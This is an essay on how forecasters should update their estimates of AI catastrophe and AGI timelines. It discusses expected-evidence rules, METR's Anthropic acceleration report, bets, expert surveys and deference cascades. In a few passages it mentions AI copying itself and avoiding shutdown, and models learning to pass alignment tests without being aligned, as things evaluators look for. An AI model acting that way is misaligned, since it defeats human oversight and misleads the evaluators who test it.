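Suppose Maya puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain warning sign will appear next year, and she would raise her estimate to 50% if it did. If the sign doesn't appear, she must lower her estimate to about 7%, because 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 7.1% = 20%. If she instead plans to stay at 20% after a quiet year, the average of her future estimates is 29%, so she should either be at 29% already or plan a smaller increase if the sign appears.

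People break this rule when they count bad news as evidence but ignore its absence. Sceptics can break it too, by taking comfort when a warning sign doesn't appear even though its appearance wouldn't have worried them.

The rule also means that people shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If Maya expects to be more worried by next summer, she should be more worried now. And it limits how much a credence should swing. If someone starts at a credence of p and revises it many times, the squares of the changes should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p). For a starting credence of 50%, the limit is 0.25, and each swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the total. Someone who swings that far every three months will pass the limit in about a year and a half. One person could do this by chance, but a group whose members regularly do it is probably reacting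 to noise.

### Later, then earlier

Many readers took the title of the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later. AGI can't arrive before today but could take many decades, and those late possibilities pull the median past the most likely year.

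In a mid-2025 comment on Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, about a year later than he had thought a year earlier. He found it "really nice, psychologically" to be moving his forecast later, which he hadn't done between 2020 and 2024.

In 2026 the group's forecasts moved back. The table shows median dates for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

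| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April change to METR's improved measurements of how long a task AI can complete and to new models that had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought that this length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also required an automated coder to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much. If the length doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. Outsiders can't check his impression of the model against METR's data as they can the doubling time.

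The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. Its argument applied the rule on expected updates. If nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must count slightly in its favour.

The August forecast added two new methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain the second with a calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their unaided speed, a gain of 1, and that an automated coder would raise this to 20 times, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that would take 21 months and give a date of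 May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's own staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would give November 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, and the authors wrote that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR published an estimate that was very unlikely under their model.

### The surprise in November

METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

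They changed their forecasts a great deal. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In November, everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

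One surprise doesn't prove that the model was bad, because the measurement could be wrong instead. Suppose the chance under the old model that AI was speeding up progress this much was 4%, and that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 10% if it wasn't. After the report, the chance that it is real is 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. Anyone more confident than that must trust METR's report more or the old model less.

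The authors decided that their model had been wrong. They tried changing its inputs and structure to find out why, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion. Among other patterns, they inferred that each further gain in AI's general ability now speeds up research more than the last one did. They deserve credit for publishing the 4% figure, which an outsider would have struggled to work out. But until they know what went wrong, their new dates deserve less confidence than their old ones seemed to deserve.

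Those dates came from several methods. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Another method was to run the old model and keep only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Those runs were unlikely under the model, and in a typical one AI could choose experiments as well as a median researcher by September 2026. Several of the methods used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used data from different companies.

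### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is unusual because outsiders saw a company's internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where it was least certain.

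The published part also allows a wide range of estimates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, which drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. That would hardly have surprised Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller on messier work.

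Mowshowitz thought that people who changed their minds a lot because of METR's report had made a mistake earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and six weeks before the report Anthropic had published an estimate that the speedup was at least 1.5 times. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asked in a later post. By the rule, he is right to the extent that the report was predictable. But a big revision doesn't always mean there was an earlier mistake. Maya was right to be at 20% before the warning sign appeared, even though she then rightly moved to 50%. People who distrusted the companies' statements also had good reason to wait for METR, since a company that sells AI may want others to think AI is improving quickly.

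In that later post, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but worried that some people were overreacting, because they now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", so his disagreement with the AI Futures Project is small. If he means 45% and they mean 60%, the absence of such a researcher in 2027 would favour his forecast over theirs by only 1.4 to 1.

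Other people's forecasts have swung in the same way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how people doubted early dates in 2025, and then in early 2026 many experts suddenly predicted that an "intelligence explosion" was imminent. It says AI had just been getting "a bit more useful every month" through the earlier swings, which would mean that opinion changed more than the technology did.

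### A proposal to stop and think in 2028

In mid-2025 Valentine, who had joined the rationalist community in 2011, suggested that its members choose a date for reconsidering their focus on doom. If 2028 arrived and the situation felt "basically like it does today", they should ask whether something other than evidence was keeping them frightened. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. Investors give these orders in advance because they find it hard to admit a mistake while they are losing money.

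Valentine granted that the danger from AI was real but distrusted the desperate tone, comparing it to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever while repeating. Valentine suggested that some members might be carrying distress from early childhood and expressing it through stories about the end of the world, but wasn't sure and admitted that the idea would be hard to disprove. A commenter replied that even if the forecasts turned out to be distorted, there was no particular reason to blame childhood distress.

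The most damaging reply was about the date. Another commenter wrote that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and that a quiet 2028 would be unsurprising under about 80% of the forecasts people had registered. Valentine hadn't known this because he had heard almost entirely from people who expected AGI within a few years. The commenter agreed that the shortest forecasts get the most attention, and expected many people to conclude that the movement had confidently predicted an early date. Valentine was also reluctant to wait another decade, because he thought people who were avoiding the question would find new reasons to avoid it then.

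Another commenter pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive but not about how dangerous it will be. The obvious way to find out is to build it, which the commenter compared to "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". Before then, it would be reassuring if the first superintelligent systems needed enormous computing power to run, or if better algorithms arrived more slowly even though programmers had better AI tools. METR's findings are evidence against such a slowdown, since METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

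One commenter described changing his mind twice about when superintelligence would arrive. In the mid-2000s he expected it between 2035 and 2045. By about 2018 he had moved away from that forecast, largely because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, but he returned to it when such systems appeared. He said he would move away from it again if progress was still stalled in 2035, a commitment that is easier to check than a promise only to keep an open mind.

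Others objected to the policy itself, arguing that if members think the danger is a few years off, working flat out now and relaxing in 2028 gets the order backwards. In a later exchange under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a critic acknowledged that Valentine no longer favoured the policy.

The condition was also vague. Valentine asked readers to help define "basically like it does today", but the phrase never got a fixed definition, and 2028 could easily satisfy one definition and fail another. AI can already do far more than it could in mid-2025, but Todd found no large effect on employment or economic growth, so daily life could feel much the same.

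### Always a few years away

Valentine expected people in 2028 to say that AGI was taking a little longer than they had thought but was still just around the corner. Delaying a forecast in this way can be consistent, though critics often treat it as proof of bad faith.

Suppose a forecaster says every year that there is a 50% chance of catastrophe within the next five years. If the risk is the same each year, it is about 13% a year, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. Even if the forecaster were right, there would be a 25% chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe, and a 6% chance of twenty. The forecaster's median date would stay five years away throughout, without any dishonesty, much as a newborn might expect to live to 80 while someone who has reached 80 might expect to live to nearly 90.

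But a humble forecaster's estimate should still fall, because a decade without a catastrophe is evidence that they overestimated the risk. Suppose they start out 90% sure that the risk is 50% every five years, and leave a 10% chance that there is no risk at all. Their overall forecast for the next five years is 45%. After ten years without a catastrophe it should be 35%, and after twenty, 18%. A forecaster who still says 45% after twenty years needs a new reason for alarm, such as better AI, to offset the evidence from those years.

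Most AI forecasts don't assume a steady risk. They depend on trends that could end, and the time to check a forecast depends on when its trends are expected to end. Some of the people who replied to Valentine expected the rapid growth in computing power to slow by around 2030, since companies can't keep multiplying their spending forever. One of them therefore thought 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to reconsider. If growth does slow and AGI hasn't arrived, anyone who relied on that growth should expect a longer wait. If they still say "five years" in 2034 with the same confidence as in 2026, they will have let their forecast drift instead of revising it to account for the slowdown.

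The AI Futures Project's August forecasts included ranges, which make some of this checkable. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an automated coder would exist by April 2030, so if there isn't one by then, he was badly wrong. Lifland gave the same probability for October 2070. His forecast is humbler because it allows for more ways of being mistaken, but critics may have to wait 44 years to show that it was wrong.

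Both forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. But Cotra (2026) wrote in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. If 2030 arrives without an automated coder, the group could fairly say that this assumption had failed, or it could use a minor slowdown as an excuse. To rule out the excuse, it could state now how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast and how many months a smaller one should add.

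### Betting on the end of the world

A bet commits people more firmly than a promise to reconsider, but someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win. In a 2017 bet, the economist Bryan Caplan therefore paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above 50%. Having the use of the money for 13 years lowers that threshold. If he could earn 3% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to $147, enough to break even with a 73% chance of having to pay $200, so the bet would be worth taking for anyone who put the risk above about 27%. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to borrowing at about 5.5% above inflation, and plenty of people with no fear of AI borrow on worse terms.

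Raising the stakes would make the bet more informative, but also harder to arrange. A lender would want to know that the pessimist could pay in 2030, and a pessimist who expects to be dead has little reason to save. Soares has stopped saving for retirement. That will leave him with less money later if he is wrong, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a $100 bet, though it doesn't make his forecast any more accurate.

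People who disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe can instead bet on something that will happen sooner, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did with the International Mathematical Olympiad. The stakes can be ordinary money, and both sides will still be alive to pay. But they first have to find an event that would change their minds about the risk as well as about the speed of progress.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

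The Forecasting Research Institute searched for such events in a study of 22 forecasters in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. During the study, the worried group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

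Even that small shift had little to do with the arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups did understand each other, since each could summarise the other's case well.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if AI progressed for years without one.

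For the two typical participants whom Rosenberg and colleagues compared, the answer should reduce the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The rule on expected updates, that neither side can expect its own estimate to move on average, helps explain why the reduction is so small. If both sides agreed on how likely the dangerous abilities were to appear, they would expect the average gap to stay the same. They can expect it to shrink only if they disagree about that likelihood, so that each side expects the other to be surprised.

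The answer to a single forecasting question could still change one person's estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and finds an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to 25%. For a sceptic at 1%, a comparable event would raise the estimate to 3.4%, and its absence would lower it to 0.4%. The sceptic's higher estimate would still be below the worried participant's lower one.

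The best questions were mostly different for the two groups. The worried participants' were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways. Questions about AI's economic effects over the next few years and about many measures of its abilities turned out to be weak for both groups.

The more useful questions may be harder to answer. Cotra warns that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. If METR reports in 2030 that it found nothing dangerous, the worried group may reasonably wonder whether the tests missed something. They should decide before then how much such a report would reassure them.

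The two groups were much closer on the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making most people miserable, and the median sceptic gave 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

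Some of the sceptics disliked the label, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The study's definition of catastrophe also lowered the figures. It covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a future in which people lived comfortably under AI rule.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign that surprising new information had come out, though participants may also defer to the people around them.

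## Deference, selection and independence of judgement within the movement

People who change their minds because a trusted peer did are deferring, and they are often right to. If five colleagues see a fracture in an X-ray where you see none, you should look again. It is harder to say what you should believe if you look again and still see nothing. The rationalist community has argued about this for years, partly because its members often disagree with experts.

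Epistemic modesty is the doctrine that you should move your credence towards that of experts, or of people as well informed as you are. It is stricter than humility. An engineer who learns that most of the profession distrusts her unusual design can be humble by adding a fail-safe and still back the design, but to be modest she would have to give up most of her confidence in it.

### The case for modesty

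*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any equally reliable person. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees, but knows that the two are equally reliable, should be 60% sure.

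Lewis thinks Adam should also say 60%, because Adam knows everything the onlooker knows. Adam may feel that Beatrice is missing something about the shape of the leaves, but she feels that he is missing something too. Over 10,000 trees, neither feeling would be right more often than the other. Adam's 80% already took the leaves into account, so if he moves back towards it because of them, he counts them twice.

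Lewis adds that the errors of many people partly cancel out. If the errors of individual thermometers are unrelated, the average reading of ten is off by about a third as much as a single reading, and the average of a hundred by a tenth as much. He also argues that experts usually know more than non-experts, who should therefore move nearly all the way to the expert view on most subjects. His rule of thumb is to find the relevant experts and believe what they agree on, and not to be confident in any answer if they disagree.

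Scott Alexander gives a more personal reason for deferring to experts in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He had read several unorthodox accounts of ancient history, and each seemed practically proven, though they couldn't all be true. He concluded that he was gullible on the subject and decided to believe the professors of archaeology instead. Finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that it is true for someone who would find a false argument just as convincing.

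Lewis acknowledges that averaging two people's estimates can give the wrong answer. In an example he takes from Hal Finney, two people each see one of two tossed coins, and both coins are heads. Each person says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%, so once they hear each other's estimates, both should say 100%. How people should respond to agreement therefore depends on the evidence behind it. Two forecasters who both reached 10% may together justify a bigger change of mind than either made alone if they used different evidence, but not if they read the same blog post.

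### Yudkowsky's case against it

Yudkowsky attacked modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that a good reasoner uses all the available evidence, including evidence about their own methods, and that modesty forbids this. He says modesty requires someone who has studied common biases and practised correcting them to ignore those details and think of themselves only as a person who believes their methods are good, a description that also fits every crank.

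Yudkowsky thinks the same rule gives absurd results elsewhere. If people who believe they are awake are dreaming a third of the time, then by the modest rule you should think there is a one in three chance that you are dreaming now. He replies that a person who is awake has evidence that a dreamer lacks, even if the dreamer can't tell the difference. He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of the world does. Any reason they give for discounting the majority will rest on their own judgement.

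Lewis accepts that people need some judgement of their own to decide whose opinions to count. He puts the probability of God's existence at about 10%, because many believers took their belief from those around them and better-informed people tend to be atheists. Yudkowsky could fairly say that this calculation leaves a lot of room for Lewis's own opinions. Lewis could reply that he is still much less certain than he would be if he trusted only himself.

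Yudkowsky defers to some people. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs, the time and money already spent that make people reluctant to abandon a bad project, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to find volunteers and improvise. The lesson failed, and afterwards he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He thinks particular people should earn deference in this way, on particular kinds of question.

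He also thinks outsiders can sometimes see where a whole profession is likely to go wrong. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose officials, he argued, kept money too tight and had little to lose personally from a bad policy. But in *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book, he warns careless readers, "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it."

Lewis would ask such a reader, "How are you better?" If economists have political biases, amateur economists probably have them too, and know less economics. He compares the contrarians he has seen praised for their judgement to venture capitalists, because both do better than chance but are still wrong more often than right.

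Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty much more seriously if its advocates outperformed him. There is good evidence for averaging opinions on ordinary questions. The combined forecasts on Metaculus and in the XPT both beat the typical individual's. But averaging works only if people first make their own guesses.

Lewis proposes keeping two credences. The first is your own view before you adjust for other people's, and you share it so that they can include it in their averages. The second is your view after that adjustment, and you use it to make decisions. This would let a researcher spend years on a theory while accepting that it is probably wrong. Lewis suspects that many people couldn't bear to do that, and that good researchers may need some overconfidence.

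Yudkowsky and Lewis would both give weight to a long, scored record of forecasts, but nobody has such a record for extinction. The argument about AI therefore depends on the evidence they disagree about. Yudkowsky trusts his own assessment of his methods, while Lewis trusts the opinions of other informed people.

### Who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe

Someone who wants to defer to others on AI risk has to choose among machine-learning researchers, safety researchers and superforecasters, because these groups disagree. In the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

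Lewis gives two examples that show how hard it is to choose which experts to defer to. In the early 1940s, most specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew that it could. In philosophy, most specialists in religion believe in God, while most other philosophers don't. The specialists have spent the most time on the arguments, but many of them chose the subject because they already believed.

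Safety researchers could resemble either the physicists or the philosophers of religion, since they know arguments that other AI researchers have never considered, but mostly entered the field because those arguments worried them. Lewis suggests checking whether members of one group change sides after talking to the other. Hinton's alarm is a point in favour of the safety researchers, but neither group changed its views much during four months of discussion in the XPT.

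It may help to ask different experts about different steps. Machine-learning researchers are well placed to say what AI will soon be able to do, but they have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a disaster. Lewis describes a similar method, in which you decide for yourself which considerations matter and defer to others on how much weight to give each. He warns that the more of these choices you make, the easier it is to reach the answer you wanted.

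Strict modesty therefore gives only a rough answer on AI. If the experts disagree this much, nobody should be as sure of catastrophe as Yudkowsky or as sure of safety as LeCun, but the rule doesn't determine whether an estimate should be 1% or 20%.

People often try to escape this problem by appealing to the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo objects to this in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*. The term originally meant forecasting from the statistics of similar past cases, but he found people also using it for extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. By his estimate, only about 20% of uses involved a set of past cases. He listed Cotra's forecast from biology both among the things people call the outside view and among those they call the inside view.

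Kokotajlo complains that people trust these other methods because forecasting from past cases has a good reputation. Psychologists have evidence that people plan better when they check how long similar projects took. That evidence doesn't support someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" and means only that it sounds weird. He wants people to say which method they are using, not to give any of them up. One reader replied that misuse is a poor reason to ban a useful term, and that remembering to take the outside view often improved his own judgement.

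People who forecast from past cases can still reach a deadlock. *Inside outside view* describes one person who forecasts the effects of the internet from the invention of agriculture and another who uses television. Each can claim to be taking the outside view, and neither can persuade the other except by arguing about the internet itself.

### How careful people can become too sure

Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, explained in his 2023 essay *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* why very high estimates of the risk made him uneasy. He considered the problem important and put the chance of doom at around 10%, but he objected to estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes. He had recently met someone who did badly on a calibration test and was 96% sure of doom by 2070.

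Sempere worried mainly that a small, intelligent community has spent years finding reasons to fear AI, while no community has put as much effort into looking for reasons not to. People who find the case for the risk absurd will usually go and do something else, so those who stay will be the ones who found it plausible, and they will get better at defending it.

One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics. Apologists have answers to all the common objections, and most atheists have never heard them, so an apologist can sincerely feel that he wins every argument. The forecaster added that defenders of evolution, who were right, once built up a similar stock of replies to creationists. Winning arguments against less prepared opponents is therefore weak evidence of being right. It would be more useful to know whether well-informed people who start out neutral tend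 to end up on one side.

Philip Trammell described the process more exactly in a blog post quoted in Noosphere89's *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025). People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who aren't impressed leave, and the rest stay for the next round. After several rounds, nearly everyone who knows the deeper arguments believes the claim. But if people chosen at random had to hear every round, most of them might not believe it.

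Suppose the case for a claim has ten steps, and 90% of people would accept any given step. If their doubts are unrelated, only about 35% will accept all ten. The other 65% will object to different steps, and nine people in ten will reject any given objection. The believers could easily conclude that the sceptics, though a majority, are confused, because their objections differ and each has so little support.

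Sempere had heard worried people say that newcomers, whom they could convince in individual conversations, each had their own reason for rejecting the argument. He wanted people to collect all the evidence on both sides and weigh it together.

A group can end up too confident even if its members fairly judge every argument they see, because some arguments never reach them.

Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts. Many early arguments about AI imagined a program that works out the best way to achieve a fixed goal, and he wasn't sure which of them apply to systems that learn from huge amounts of data. He compared them to the argument for taxing only the value of land. The supply of land is fixed, so in theory the tax shouldn't discourage useful activity. In practice, officials have to estimate what a plot would be worth without its buildings, and they can get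 it wrong. The argument can then fail even if each step is valid, because what officials tax isn't exactly the value of the land.

This worry concerns the meaning of the steps as well as their probabilities, so it differs from the multiple-stage fallacy. Sempere suggested adding a step to the calculation to estimate how likely the whole way of thinking is to be right, and what the risk is if it isn't. Suppose someone's argument gives an 80% risk, they think there is a 60% chance that its concepts are sound, and they would put the risk at 5% otherwise. Their overall estimate should be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5%, or 50%.

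One critic of the essay replied that the move to learning systems made him more worried, because nobody can easily see how such systems reach their answers or control which goals they learn. He also thought that even if ten times as much effort went into finding reasons to worry, this would matter much less after a thousand arguments than after ten. After a thousand, people on both sides should have found most of the important ones. This is a good reply if the search has been wide, but people with the same starting assumptions could produce a thousand arguments and all miss the same thing.

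Sempere's last concern was social pressure. He had noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and suspected this was partly because they wanted to fit in. He quoted a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, who had since left, as writing that the centre "always fetishized the end of the world" and tried to recruit participants to work on AI risk. Sempere had attended two of the centre's workshops and found neither dishonest. He also thought people outside the community faced more social pressure to dismiss the risk than people inside it faced to accept it.

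Sempere offered these only as personal impressions. He wrote that he was largely reacting to views he had met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. He also worried that his reasons for distrusting arguments might make it impossible for any argument to change his mind. That is a real danger, because a person can dismiss any well-developed case by pointing out that believers developed it.

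### Why twenty opinions can be worth two

Selection affects who joins a group, and deference affects what its members say. Suppose Adam tells a group that he is 80% sure a tree is an oak. Beatrice privately puts it at 40%, but she averages the two figures and announces 60%. Charlie also privately puts it at 40%. He averages this with the 80% and 60% he has heard, and announces 60% too. Lewis points out that the three private opinions average only 53%, and that Charlie has in effect counted Adam's opinion one and a half times.

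The error grows with the group. If everyone else who arrives also privately thinks 40% and follows the same procedure, they will all announce 60%. In a group of twenty, the average private opinion would be 42%, but a visitor would hear 60% from nineteen people and 80% from one. This is a deference cascade, in which each person has tried to be modest and together they have hidden that nearly all of them think the tree probably isn't an oak.

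A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each guess is a weighted average of the person's own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more people defer to the crowd, the longer its average takes to approach the true weight. If they give the crowd's average half the weight, the average of 20 guesses is about as accurate as that of 10 independent guesses, but if they give it nine-tenths, the average of 20 is less accurate than that of two independent guesses.

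People can also make the same mistake without copying each other, for example because they have read the same books. If the errors of any two people in a group of n have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0 means that people's errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent judgements is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9.

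| People | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Adding more people to an average eventually stops improving it, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person and leaves the errors they share. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of a thousand people's estimates is hardly more accurate than the average of twenty.

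The formula uses the correlation between people's errors, and people who agree because they are all right have no errors to share. Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts of extinction without knowing the right answer, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But forecasters' errors about AI progress do seem to be correlated, since most groups guessed too low. The same discount applies to reassuring forecasts. The XPT's superforecasters discussed the questions in teams and have similar habits of thought, so their low median should count as far fewer independent opinions than there were superforecasters.

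In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, answered a survey that asked which three people or groups they deferred to most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

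The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. Anyone who deferred to all three therefore got fewer than three independent opinions. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have named themselves because the community admires people who form their own views.

Cotra's popular 2020 report greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Anyone who took their timeline from it inherited this mistake, and two people who did so would have seemed to confirm each other's views. The mistake made them expect AGI too late, so deference within the movement doesn't always make people more alarmed.

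*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people say whose views they are repeating, and suggests that discussions of p(doom) may need the same advice. The advice is hard to follow because, as a comment on the piece warns, listeners who hear technical reasons for a date may believe they are weighing those reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. Sam Clarke, who ran the survey, replied that he had often done this himself.

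Some forecasters try to follow Lewis's advice to keep two numbers, one that defers to other people's views and one that doesn't. The forecaster in *Broad timelines* usually states probabilities close to the ones they would give without deferring, to avoid starting a cascade. They say the two are hard to separate because they formed their views by talking to many other people.

### What AI experts know about the arguments

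If the arguments for the risk are good, people who know them should be more worried. Severin Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading conference, and about 10% replied. Of the respondents who gave their occupation, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

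Field asked them how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. The table gives the results.

| Idea | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or have only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (giving AI the goals people would have if they were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

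Only 21% of these experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract describes this as the share who had heard of it. Most of them therefore knew little about an idea that Carlsmith's argument depends on.

People who knew more about AI safety concepts were more worried about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The link between familiarity and concern is weak by most standards, though Field calls it strong.

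He suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and cites him as showing that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to safety ideas than others. This is possible, since people can't have rejected an argument they have never heard, and learning why an AI might resist being switched off is a good reason to doubt that an off switch will always work.

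But Trammell's filter would produce the same result even if the arguments were bad. People who find AI risk plausible keep reading and learn the vocabulary, while others stop. Someone who can explain what a trine is probably takes astrology more seriously than most people do, and someone who can explain genetic drift is probably more likely to accept evolution. Knowledge goes with belief in both cases, so we can't use that correlation to determine which belief is true.

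The problem is clearest among the safety researchers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics gave it 3.27 and industry respondents 3.57. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that supported Field's research, and there were probably seven of them, since all their averages are multiples of one-seventh. They had chosen to work on AI safety, so they would have known its vocabulary and taken the risk seriously whether or not one caused the other.

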